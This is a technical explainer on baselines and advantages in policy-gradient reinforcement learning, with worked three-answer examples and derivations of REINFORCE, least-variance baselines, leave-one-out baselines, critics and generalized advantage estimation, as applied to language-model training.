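# Advantage baselines in policy-gradient training and the counterfactual comparisons they imply

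## How policy-gradient training uses a baseline

Policy-gradient methods are a family of algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. These methods adjust a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. Here the policy is a model with adjustable parameters. The policy produces actions, something outside it scores the results, and the algorithm changes the parameters to make actions with good scores more probable and actions with bad scores less probable. OpenAI trained a system to play the video game Dota 2 this way. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, policy-gradient algorithms also popularised the tuning of language models on people's judgements of their answers.

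Policy-gradient training compares each reward with a reference number called the *baseline*. A reward of 0.7 is high if the policy usually earns 0.3 but low if it usually earns 0.9. The algorithm subtracts the baseline from the reward to get the *advantage*, then makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Common baselines include a running average of past rewards, a second model's prediction, and the mean reward of several answers to the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, uses the last of these.

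Under a few conditions, changing the baseline does not change the average update, taken over everything the policy might have sampled. The proof is short and dates from 1992. It applies only to that average. Any single update can change a great deal with the baseline, and may even make an action less likely when a different baseline would have made it more likely.

### Returns, values and advantages

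Write $s$ for the situation (the literature says "state"), $a$ for the action and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to $a$ in $s$. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, with a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$. The *return* is the total reward that follows an action, up to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

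The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Language-model training nearly always uses $\gamma = 1$. Lambert argues that the reward scores the complete answer, so discounting would weaken the contribution of earlier words for no principled reason.

Three averages of the return do most of the work in the theory. Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defines them as follows:

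$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s]$$

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s, a]$$

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

$V$ is the *value function*, the expected return from a situation under the current policy. $Q$ is the *action value*, the expected return after taking a particular action in that situation and then following the policy. $A$ is the advantage in the strict sense, $Q - V$. The value function is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, so the strict advantages in any situation average to zero under the same weighting. An excellent action therefore has an advantage of zero if the policy always takes it. All three quantities depend on the policy, as the subscript $\pi$ indicates, so they shift as training changes it.

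In practice, the exact $Q$ and $V$ are unknown. An algorithm has one sampled return $G_t$ and a baseline $b$, and people also call $G_t - b$ the advantage. When $b$ equals $V_\pi(s)$, this difference is a noisy estimate of the strict advantage. With another baseline, it estimates the action value minus that baseline. One way to estimate $V$ or $Q$ is to use a learned model called a *critic*.

### The REINFORCE update

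The aim of training is to raise the expected return, $J(\theta)$. Ordinary gradient ascent would require differentiating the reward with respect to the parameters, which is usually impossible because the reward comes from a source such as a human rater, a game score or a program that checks a sum. The parameters affect the reward only by changing which actions the policy samples.

A small identity gets round the problem. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) / \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, and so $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. For a task with a single action and reward $R(s,a)$,

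$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The right-hand side is an average over actions that the policy samples, so an algorithm can estimate the gradient by sampling an action, observing its reward, and multiplying that reward by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. This factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more probable. The reward scales the step in that direction, and the algorithm doesn't need to differentiate the reward.

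With several steps the argument is nearly the same. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish on differentiation because they do not contain $\theta$. One further simplification, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through term by term, removes from each action's weight the rewards that came before it, since an action cannot affect the past. With $\gamma = 1$ this leaves

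$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The baseline enters with Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Williams studied networks whose units produce random outputs, and proposed changing each weight $w$ after each trial by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \ln g}{\partial w},$$

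where $g$ is the probability of the output that the unit actually produced, $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $b$ is what Williams called a reinforcement baseline. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for the right-hand side: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is $\alpha$, the offset reinforcement is $r - b$, and the characteristic eligibility is the derivative of the log-probability. Each weight may even have a baseline of its own.

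Williams's main result covers tasks in which the reward depends only on the latest input and output. A second version handles episodes with one reward at the end. It adds up the eligibilities from every step and multiplies the sum by the same $r - b$. Williams found this version especially slow, which he attributed to its spreading credit or blame evenly over all past steps. Much of today's language-model training also gives a single score at the end, for an answer thousands of words long.

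The weight can also be something other than a sampled return. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) shows how to write the gradient so that an approximate action-value or advantage function can help estimate it. This result is the theoretical basis for methods with a critic.

### What an action is in language-model training

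A language model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so "the action" could mean at least three things.

The action can be a single token, in which case the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. It can be the whole answer, with the prompt alone as the situation. Or it can be a *turn*, which is everything the model writes before something outside it replies. A turn is the natural unit when a model calls a search engine, reads the results and continues. Murphy's overview lists turn-level training among the methods for multi-turn tasks.

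The first two views share most of their arithmetic. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so making the answer more probable means following the sum of the tokens' gradients. The views differ in the advantage that multiplies each token's gradient. Under the whole-answer view, Lambert explains, the algorithm computes one advantage and applies it to every token. Under the token view, which usually uses a critic, each token gets its own advantage, and a good answer may contain tokens with negative advantages.

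In multi-turn training, a search engine's or human user's replies add randomness from outside the policy. Within a single answer, all the randomness comes from the policy's own sampling, because each new state is just the previous text plus one token.

The choice also determines what a baseline can depend on, since it may depend on the situation but not on the action. A baseline for a single token can use the prompt and every earlier token in the answer, but a baseline for a whole answer can use only the prompt, because all the answer's tokens are part of the action.

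### An example with three answers

In this example, each action is a whole answer, and the model can give only three answers to the prompt, A, B and C. Their rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, as in a three-action problem from *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020). The probabilities are chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Answer | Reward | Probability | Strict advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
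| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | −0.55 |

The mean reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55. This is the value function for the prompt, and subtracting it from each reward gives the last column.

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per answer, a *logit* $h$, and converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(k) = e^{h_k} / \sum_j e^{h_j}$. The derivative of the sampled answer's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, and the derivative with respect to any other answer's logit is minus that other answer's probability. With the logits in the order A, B, C, sampling A therefore gives the direction (0.8, −0.5, −0.3), sampling B gives (−0.2, 0.5, −0.3) and sampling C gives (−0.2, −0.5, 0.7).

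REINFORCE multiplies the direction by reward minus baseline. With a learning rate of 1, these are the possible updates:

| Sampled answer | Update with baseline 0 | Update with baseline 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| A (probability 0.2) | (0.8, −0.5, −0.3) | (0.36, −0.225, −0.135) |
| B (probability 0.5) | (−0.14, 0.35, −0.21) | (−0.03, 0.075, −0.045) |
| C (probability 0.3) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.11, 0.275, −0.385) |
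| Average | (0.09, 0.075, −0.165) | (0.09, 0.075, −0.165) |

The two columns differ in every row for a sampled answer, but their averages are identical. With baseline 0, sampling the worthless answer C changes nothing, so C becomes less probable only when A or B is sampled. A sample of C does produce a large update against C when the baseline is 0.55, but it also raises B's logit more than A's, although A is the better answer. This happens because a single sample of C contains no information about the rewards of A and B, so the split between them depends on their current probabilities. Only averaging over the other samples corrects it.

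If the baseline is 0.8, B's reward is 0.1 below it, so sampling B changes the logits by (0.02, −0.05, 0.03) and makes B less probable. The average change over all three answers is still (0.09, 0.075, −0.165).

Each of these averages equals the answer's probability times its strict advantage. A's advantage is three times B's, but A comes up less than half as often, so its logit rises only slightly faster. Applying the average update once moves the probabilities to about 0.216, 0.532 and 0.251 and raises the mean reward from 0.55 to about 0.589.

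### Why the average stays the same

Nothing in this agreement depends on the particular numbers or on the softmax function. The general argument takes five steps.

1. In any situation the policy's probabilities sum to one, whatever the parameters: $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 1$.
2. The derivative of a constant is zero, so $\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$. Whatever probability one action gains, the others lose.
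3. Replacing $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ by $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ turns this sum into an average over sampled actions: $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)] = 0$.
4. A baseline $b(s)$ that is the same for every action comes outside the average, so $\mathbb{E}[b(s) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)] = b(s) \cdot 0 = 0$.
5. Hence $\mathbb{E}[(R - b)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = \mathbb{E}[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = \nabla_\theta J$.

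Step 3 holds for the three answers. For the logit of A, the average is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0, and the averages for the other two logits are also 0.

The baseline can be random, such as a noisy prediction or an average of earlier rewards, as long as its value is statistically independent of the sampled action within a given situation. Its mean then replaces $b(s)$ in step 4, as in Williams's proof. In a task with many time steps, the argument applies at each one separately. It also justifies the simplification in Murphy's derivation. Rewards received before the policy samples an action are already fixed, so they act like a baseline and contribute nothing to the gradient on average.

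Williams's theorem is slightly more general than step 5. If all weights share one learning rate $\alpha$, the expected update is $\alpha$ times the gradient of the expected reward. If the rates differ but are all positive, the expected update may not point in the gradient's direction, but it still points uphill unless the gradient is zero. Williams noted that the theorem does not determine where a long run of random updates will end. No general convergence theory for these algorithms existed at the time.

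### The conditions

The result holds under four conditions.

- **The baseline is independent of the sampled action.** It may vary with the situation. Step 4 needs this.
- **The data come from the current policy.** The probabilities that generate the samples must be the ones in the gradient. Lambert notes that large-scale language-model training usually meets this condition only approximately.
- **No quantity that depends on the policy rescales the rewards.** Subtracting a number is harmless, and the proof does not extend to dividing by one that moves with the policy.
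- **One sample's reward does not depend on the other samples.** The proof treats $R(s,a)$ as a property of the situation and the action, with at most some independent noise.

### Variance, and the reason to subtract anything

A baseline drops out of the average update, but it can reduce *variance*, the amount by which single updates scatter around their average. Training estimates that average from a limited batch of samples, so the more the updates scatter, the more of each step is noise. Williams conceded that the theorem applies equally to every permitted baseline and so gives no basis for choosing among them.

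In the three-answer example, the variance is the average squared distance between an update and the mean update, counting all three logits. It is about 0.248 with a baseline of 0 and about 0.074 with a baseline of 0.55. Averaging over a batch divides the variance by the batch size, so training without the baseline would need about 3.4 times as many samples for an equally precise step.

The gap can be far larger. Adding 100 to every reward, so that A, B and C earn 101, 100.7 and 100, changes neither the ranking nor the expected update. But with a baseline of 0, every sampled answer now gets a large push upward, and the variance exceeds 6,200. A typical single update is about 79 units long, while the average it is meant to estimate is 0.2 units long. The pushes cancel only over a very large number of samples. Raising the baseline to 100.55 restores exactly the small updates in the table above,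 because a baseline removes the part of the reward that all actions share, which carries no information about which to prefer.

This is also why subtracting a baseline *usually* lowers the variance and does not always do so. As Chung and colleagues note, the variance is a quadratic function of the baseline. In the example it equals approximately

$$0.248 - 0.658\,b + 0.62\,b^2.$$

Any baseline between 0 and about 1.06 gives lower variance than no baseline. The variance is lowest near 0.53, which is close to the mean reward but not equal to it, so a rough estimate of the mean captures most of the benefit here. A large overestimate is harmful, however, as a baseline of 2 raises the variance to about 1.41, more than five times the variance with no baseline.

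Williams describes Richard Sutton's reinforcement comparison scheme, in which the baseline is a running average that moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the latest reward after each trial. This baseline satisfies the independence condition as long as its current value does not depend on the current output or reward. In Sutton's 1984 tests on single-unit networks, REINFORCE with this baseline outperformed every other algorithm tested. Williams concluded from the wider set of experiments that an adaptive baseline could greatly speed up convergence and, in some cases, also change the qualitative behaviour of learning. Variance alone does not explain the second effect. Chung and colleagues constructed a problem in which, under a modified gradient update, the minimum-variance baseline can leave the policy stuck on an inferior action, while a higher-variance baseline leads to the best one.

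## What comparison a baseline makes

So far, the reason for using a baseline has been statistical, since subtracting one usually reduces the noise in each update. Textbooks often add a second reading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, describes the advantage as a measure of whether an action was better or worse than the policy's typical action in the same situation. On this reading, a baseline represents a set of alternatives, and training reinforces an action for doing better than them.

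1. When the policy samples an action, the update makes that action more probable if its reward exceeds the baseline and less probable if its reward falls short.
2. Many baselines equal the expected reward of some set of alternatives, such as the things the policy usually does.
3. With such a baseline, therefore, training reinforces an action for doing better than those alternatives.

Premise 1 follows directly from the REINFORCE formula, but only for this sample's contribution to the update. Other samples in the batch may contribute in the opposite direction.

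Premise 2 needs more care because "some set of alternatives" is very easy to satisfy. Any number between the lowest and highest available rewards is the expected reward of some mixture of actions. In the example where answers A, B and C earn 1, 0.7 and 0, a baseline of 0.8 is the expected reward of giving A 80% of the time and C otherwise. Nobody has a reason to care about beating that mixture. The premise has content only if someone can describe the alternatives without first looking at the baseline.

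### Four questions

A description of the alternatives is complete when it answers four questions:

- What changes, compared with what really happened?
- What takes its place?
- What stays the same?
- How do events continue afterwards?

When the action is a whole answer and the baseline is the value function, the advantage compares that answer with another drawn from the same policy for the same prompt. No later steps enter the comparison, since the reward arrives as soon as the answer is complete.

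A running average of past rewards makes a looser comparison. Most of the recent trials had other prompts, so the prompt changes along with the answer. Say the running average is 0.55 and the policy now meets a hard prompt on which it usually earns 0.1. An answer that earns 0.4 is far better than the policy's usual attempt at this prompt, yet the update makes it less probable. (The expected update is still correct, because worse answers to the same prompt receive a larger push downward.)

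A baseline requires a choice of what to compare the action with. In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) start from the statistical definition of a causal effect as the outcome of one treatment minus what would have happened under another. They point out that this is clear enough with two treatments, but that with many actions it is ambiguous which one to compare with. They choose "what would have happened normally", meaning the average over the policy's own choices, and the resulting effect on the return equals the strict advantage.

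*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a method for dividing credit among the steps of an episode and lists three possible replacements for an action: a uniformly random action, the action of a fixed reference policy, and an action from the current policy. For answer B, the choice of replacement can change the sign of the comparison. B beats a uniformly random answer by 0.133 and the current policy's average by 0.15, but it loses by 0.3 to a reference policy that always gives A.

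A small example from the same authors shows why the continuation matters. An agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, the last action decides the reward, 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. On the "luck" branch, a fair coin decides it. If the policy picks its last action at random, both branches are worth 0.5 and neither first action has any advantage. If the policy has learned the right last action but still picks its first action at random, the skill branch is worth 1 and the average over both branches is 0.75. Choosing skill then has an advantage of 0.25, even though the environment and the first choice are the same as before.

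Sometimes the rewards that follow an action cancel out of its advantage. In an example from Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, the agent repeatedly goes up for a reward of 1 or down for 0, and reaches the same next state either way. The action value of "up" includes every later reward, so it rises whenever the policy improves at a later step. Subtracting the value function removes those later rewards and leaves 1 minus the probability of going up at the current step. They prove that the cancellation holds from any later point at which the expected future return no longer depends on the present action. They also tracked a policy learning a version of Breakout, and found that the advantages changed less from one update to the next than the action values did. They do not expect such stability where actions lead into completely different branches, as in the skill-and-luck example.

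### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

A baseline can carry three claims of increasing strength, even when the number is the same.

In the weakest interpretation, the baseline is a prediction. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) describes the value function as the Bayes-optimal predictor of the reward under the current policy, which here means the forecast with the smallest mean squared error for a given prompt. A positive advantage then means that the reward was higher than predicted. This involves no comparison with alternative actions, because a forecaster could make the prediction from a record of past rewards without knowing what other actions were available.

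An *interventional* claim concerns what would happen, on average, if the policy took a given action. Predictions don't generally support such claims. For example, patients who choose a drug may differ from those who refuse it, so the average outcome among those who take it may not reflect the drug's effect. In policy-gradient training, however, the policy chooses its action randomly given the situation, much as a clinical trial assigns treatments. As long as the recorded situation includes everything the policy used, no hidden factor can influence both the action and the reward, so the average reward observed after an action equals the average reward if the policy were made to take it. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues say they don't need special causal methods because there are no such hidden factors, but they expect to need them when the agent observes only part of its environment.

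A *counterfactual* claim describes what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently and the chance events had been the same. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) note in a footnote to *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that action values concern "What would happen if", not "What would have happened if".

*Structural causal models* make this difference exact. Such a model writes every quantity as a fixed function of its causes and a noise term, so that all the randomness sits in the noise. For a decision process, the next state is a function of the current state, the action and some noise, and so is the reward. Answering an interventional question means fixing the action, drawing fresh noise and averaging the results. A counterfactual takes three steps, which Mesnard and colleagues list as follows:

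1. *Abduction*: infer the noise from what actually happened.
2. *Intervention*: set the action to the alternative.
3. *Prediction*: run the functions again with the inferred noise.

Suppose an agent chooses left or right, and each side gives a reward of 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The agent chose right and received 1. What left would have given depends on how the rewards are generated. If one hidden coin flip decides whether both sides give 1 or neither does, left would have given 1. If the flip decides which side gives 1, left would have given 0. If each side has its own coin, the best estimate for left is 0.5. The agent can't tell these mechanisms apart from its data, however long it plays, because it never sees both sides on the same trial. The action values and the value function are 0.5 in all three cases.

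Data alone therefore determine the answer to the interventional question here, but not to the counterfactual one. More generally, as Mesnard and colleagues note, several structural models may fit the same distribution. Li, Lee and Bareinboim choose among them by assuming that every combination of state and action has its own independent noise, which amounts to choosing the mechanism with two coins. They correctly observe that this assumption restricts only how the decision process is represented as a causal model, not the process itself, but this also makes their counterfactual answers depend partly on a convention.

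They criticize the ordinary advantage for how it assigns credit on the skill-and-luck task with a random policy. They hold that the first action deserves more credit in a run that succeeded through skill than in one that succeeded through luck, but the advantage gives it zero in both. Zero is the right answer to the interventional question, because the two branches are equally good for that policy. It is a poor answer only for someone who wants an account of one particular run.

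In language-model training, the reward an alternative action would earn on average is sometimes the same as the reward it would have earned on this occasion. This is true when the action is a whole answer and a program scores it deterministically, because no randomness remains once the answer is fixed. When the actions are single tokens, the two rewards can differ, because the policy samples the rest of the answer at random. Mesnard and colleagues observe that later actions count as chance when the task is to credit an earlier one.

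The usual advantage estimate compares the reward from one trial, which includes that trial's luck, with a baseline that averages over luck. A poor action with a lucky outcome can therefore get a positive advantage estimate. Baselines that use later information are meant to remove this mismatch.

### Any constant gives the same expected update

*The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013) restates Williams's result for an arbitrary constant. A baseline of −5 therefore gives the same expected update as a baseline equal to the policy's mean reward, even though no answer in the three-answer example earns a reward near −5. A sceptic might object that a baseline of −5 compares an answer with nothing, and that interpreting baselines as comparisons is pointless if the comparison doesn't affect the average update.

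The sceptic is right about the expected update. In the example, the expected change in each answer's logit is the answer's probability times its strict advantage, whatever the baseline. The update therefore compares each answer with the policy's own average even when the baseline is zero, because probabilities must sum to one. No constant baseline adds or replaces that comparison, so subtracting a reference policy's mean reward does not change the goal from earning more reward to beating the reference policy.

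The baseline determines what happens on a single sample. With a baseline of −5, even the worthless C gets a push upward, and such pushes can change the course of a training run. The argument therefore shows only that an action that beats the alternatives gets a push upward *from that sample*.

### The baseline of least variance

If the purpose of a baseline is to reduce variance, the best baseline is not the average of any natural set of alternatives.

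Write $g$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The variance of a single update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2 (R-b)^2\big] - \|\nabla_\theta J\|^2,$$

and only the first term contains $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2 R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\big]}.$$

The baseline that minimizes variance, $b^*$, is an average reward in which each action is weighted by its probability times its squared gradient size. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, prove this formula for tasks with many steps and partial observation. They also show that any other baseline $b$ adds variance equal to its squared distance from $b^*$, weighted by the squared gradient size. For a single situation, this is $(b-b^*)^2\,\mathbb{E}[\|g\|^2]$.

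For a softmax policy, the weights are easy to calculate. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a closed form for the squared gradient with respect to the logits, $1 - 2\pi(a) + \sum_k \pi(k)^2$. In the three-answer example, this is 0.98 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.78 for C. Multiplying by the probabilities and rescaling to sum to one gives weights of about 0.316, 0.306 and 0.377, so $b^* \approx 0.531$. B gets less than a third of the weight even though the policy chooses it half of the time.

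Two models that behave identically can have different least-variance baselines, because the weights depend on how the parameters produce the model's probabilities. The alternatives therefore can't be described in terms of behaviour alone, even though 0.531 could be called the expected reward of a policy that uses the three weights as its probabilities.

The value function, 0.55, is close to $b^*$ here, but it isn't always. *ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives a counterexample with two actions that earn 0 and 1. The policy has a single parameter and takes the better action with probability $p$, so the exact value function is also $p$. The variance is $p(1-p)^3$ without a baseline and $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$ with the value function as the baseline, which is larger when $p > 2/3$.

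Dayan derived the least-variance baseline for two actions in 1990, and Weaver and Tao later rederived it. It weights each action's reward by the probability of the *other* action, which gives $1-p$ here. The table shows the case $p = 0.9$, where the true gradient is 0.09.

| Baseline | Update after the better action | Update after the worse action | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0009 |
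| 0.9 (value function) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.0576 |
| 0.1 (least variance) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

With the value function as the baseline, the policy's rare mistakes produce very large updates, while its usual successes produce almost none. The variance is 64 times what it would be with no baseline. With the baseline that minimizes variance, either action gives the true gradient.

Dayan's formula can be read in terms of alternatives, as the expected reward of letting the policy choose and then doing the opposite. This reading doesn't carry over to larger problems. With three answers, letting the policy choose and then drawing one of the other two in proportion to their probabilities earns 0.523 on average, but the least-variance baseline is 0.531.

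So the common statement that the value function minimises variance, made for example in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), is false in general. *Shrinking the Variance* is more careful and presents the value function as the result of a standard, often unstated, simplification that ignores gradient sizes. The simplification adds little variance when gradient size and reward are nearly unrelated, and none when they are uncorrelated, since $b^*$ is then the plain mean reward. Weaver and Tao also found that in continuing tasks, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. On a three-state test problem, it moved from about 0.6 of the average at a discount factor of 0.4 to very near the average at 0.99.

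The counterexample is also extreme, and value baselines often help in practice. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf found that a learned value baseline reduced the variance of the first update by roughly 30% compared with no baseline, for three Qwen3 language models on mathematics problems.

Researchers training language models have nonetheless begun to restore the weights, usually approximately, because exact gradient sizes take a lot of computation. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) assumes that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size, so it uses an answer's length in place of its squared gradient size. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) weights the other answers in a group by their squared gradient sizes. Li, Xu and colleagues compute a separate baseline for each token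 position, weighting each answer by the squared logit gradients it has accumulated so far. They report that groups of 4 answers then performed as well as groups of 32, with over 65% fewer tokens.

If gains of that size hold up, they are a good reason to give up an easily interpreted comparison. They are not evidence against interpreting a baseline as a comparison where that interpretation applies. Premise 2 covers many baselines but not all, and a baseline chosen purely to minimise variance may not correspond to anything identifiable that the action is being compared with.

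### Leaving out the chosen action

The value function averages over an odd set of alternatives, because the set includes the action being evaluated, and an alternative should presumably be a different action. If the policy gives an answer 99% of the time, 99% of the comparison is between that answer and itself.

The comparison with the other actions alone is easy to derive. Let $V_{-a}$ be the policy's expected return when it takes any action except $a$, with the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. The value function is a weighted average of the two cases:

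$$V = \pi(a)\,Q(a) + (1-\pi(a))\,V_{-a}.$$

Subtracting both sides from $Q(a)$ gives $Q(a) - V = (1-\pi(a))\,(Q(a) - V_{-a})$, and therefore

$$Q(a) - V_{-a} = \frac{A(a)}{1-\pi(a)}.$$

For answer A this is 0.45 / 0.8 = 0.5625, for B it is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3, and for C it is −0.55 / 0.7 ≈ −0.786. The divisor is always positive, so an action beats the policy's average exactly when it beats the average of the other actions. Including the chosen action in the average only shrinks the margin.

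Using the larger margins as weights in the update would be a mistake, though, because a baseline must not depend on the sampled action, and $V_{-a}$ does (it is 0.4375 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.786 for C). The expected change in the logits becomes about (0.107, 0.137, −0.244), where the true gradient is (0.09, 0.075, −0.165). The altered update raises B by more than A, even though A is the better answer, because dividing by $1-\pi(a)$ gives extra weight to actions the policy already takes often. With only two actions, the expected update exactly doubles, which a smaller learning rate would undo, but with three or more its direction can change.

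Leave-one-out baselines avoid this defect. They average the rewards of the other answers in the group, which excludes the sample being evaluated but still allows the same action to appear in the other samples. If the policy has just produced A, each of the other samples is a fresh draw from the same policy and has a 0.2 chance of also being A. Their expected reward is 0.55 whichever answer is being evaluated, so the baseline doesn't change the expected update.

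## The value function: comparing an action with the policy's usual behaviour

Using the value function as the baseline settles all four questions about the alternatives. One action is replaced by a fresh draw from the same policy in the same situation. Everything before that action stays fixed, which in text generation means the prompt and all earlier tokens. The current policy then chooses all later actions, and the comparison averages over what it might do.

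*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the advantage as a comparison with the policy's "default behavior". This behavior can be far from the best available action, and it shifts whenever training changes the policy. In the three-answer example, the mean reward rises from 0.55 at the start to 0.905 once the probabilities reach 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

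| Answer | Reward | Early probability | Early advantage | Later probability | Later advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.205 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | −0.55 | 0.05 | −0.905 |

Answer B always earns 0.7, but training first reinforces it and later pushes it down. On average, B's logit changes by B's probability × (0.7 − mean reward), so it rises until the mean reward passes 0.7, then falls. Reinforcing B early makes sense because it draws probability away from C while A is still rare. Subtracting the best reward, 1, instead of the mean would give B an advantage of −0.3 at both stages, but training would still reinforce B early on average, because subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update.

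### Actions that depend on later steps

How the policy continues after an action matters most when the action succeeds only if later steps go well. Suppose a policy solves equations by one of two methods and picks each half of the time. The plain method works 60% of the time. The elegant method works whenever the policy gets the last step right, which it does only 20% of the time. The value function is 0.4, so choosing the elegant method has an advantage of −0.2. Training therefore makes the policy choose the elegant method less often, even though the best policy would always choose it.

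The advantage is correct for this policy. A correct last step within the elegant method has an advantage of 0.8, so the policy gets better at that step whenever it reaches it. Once the last step succeeds more than 60% of the time, the elegant method has a positive advantage and the policy starts choosing it more often again. Until then, however, the policy practises the last step less and less.

How far the method falls can be worked out exactly for a softmax policy that takes small steps along the true gradient, with separate logits for the two decisions. If $p$ is the probability of the elegant method and $q$ the success rate of its last step, then

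$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{0.6}{q} - \frac{0.4}{1-q} + 0.2\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

stays constant during training. Starting from $q = 0.2$, $p$ drops from 0.5 to about 0.24 before it recovers. Starting from $q = 0.05$, it drops to about 1 in 24,000. With exact gradients the policy would still recover eventually, but a policy that learns from samples would hardly ever try the elegant method again. Changing the baseline does not help with the average path, which is the gradient of the expected return. Extra practice at the last step would, for instance by starting some episodes there.

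### Training a critic

Most algorithms that use the value function estimate it with a critic $V_\phi$. After each batch, the algorithm adjusts the critic's parameters $\phi$ to reduce the squared error $\sum_t (V_\phi(s_t) - G_t)^2$ between the critic's forecast for each situation $s_t$ and the return $G_t$ that followed it. This moves the critic towards the value function, because the value function is the forecast with the smallest mean squared error.

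Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy, normally uses a critic. In language-model training, Lambert explains, the critic is another copy of the model that predicts a value at every token. This copy takes a lot of memory. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) reports that the critic for a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB, including the data its optimizer stores.

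A critic can do more than supply the baseline. It can also stand in for rewards that have not yet arrived, a practice called *bootstrapping*. The simplest bootstrapped advantage is the *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

$\delta_t$ is the immediate reward plus the change in predicted future return. If the critic is exact, $\delta_t$ equals the strict advantage on average over the possible next states. Within a single written answer, the chosen token fixes the next state, so $\delta_t$ equals the strict advantage without averaging. If a token raises the predicted chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, its advantage is 0.2, whatever happens later.

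### Generalized advantage estimation

The temporal-difference error relies heavily on the critic, while the full return minus $V(s_t)$ relies on one lucky or unlucky run. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analysed and popularised, blends the two. It averages estimates that wait one step, two steps, three steps and so on before bootstrapping, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ each time. The average simplifies to

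$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only the temporal-difference error remains. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the full return minus $V(s_t)$.

In a simple example, an answer has three steps, with $\gamma = 1$ and a reward of 1 at the end. The critic predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the first step and 0.4 after the second. The advantage estimates are easiest to compute backwards, since each equals its own $\delta_t$ plus $\gamma\lambda$ times the next estimate. For $\lambda = 0.9$, the third step gets 0.6, the second gets −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the first gets 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.416.

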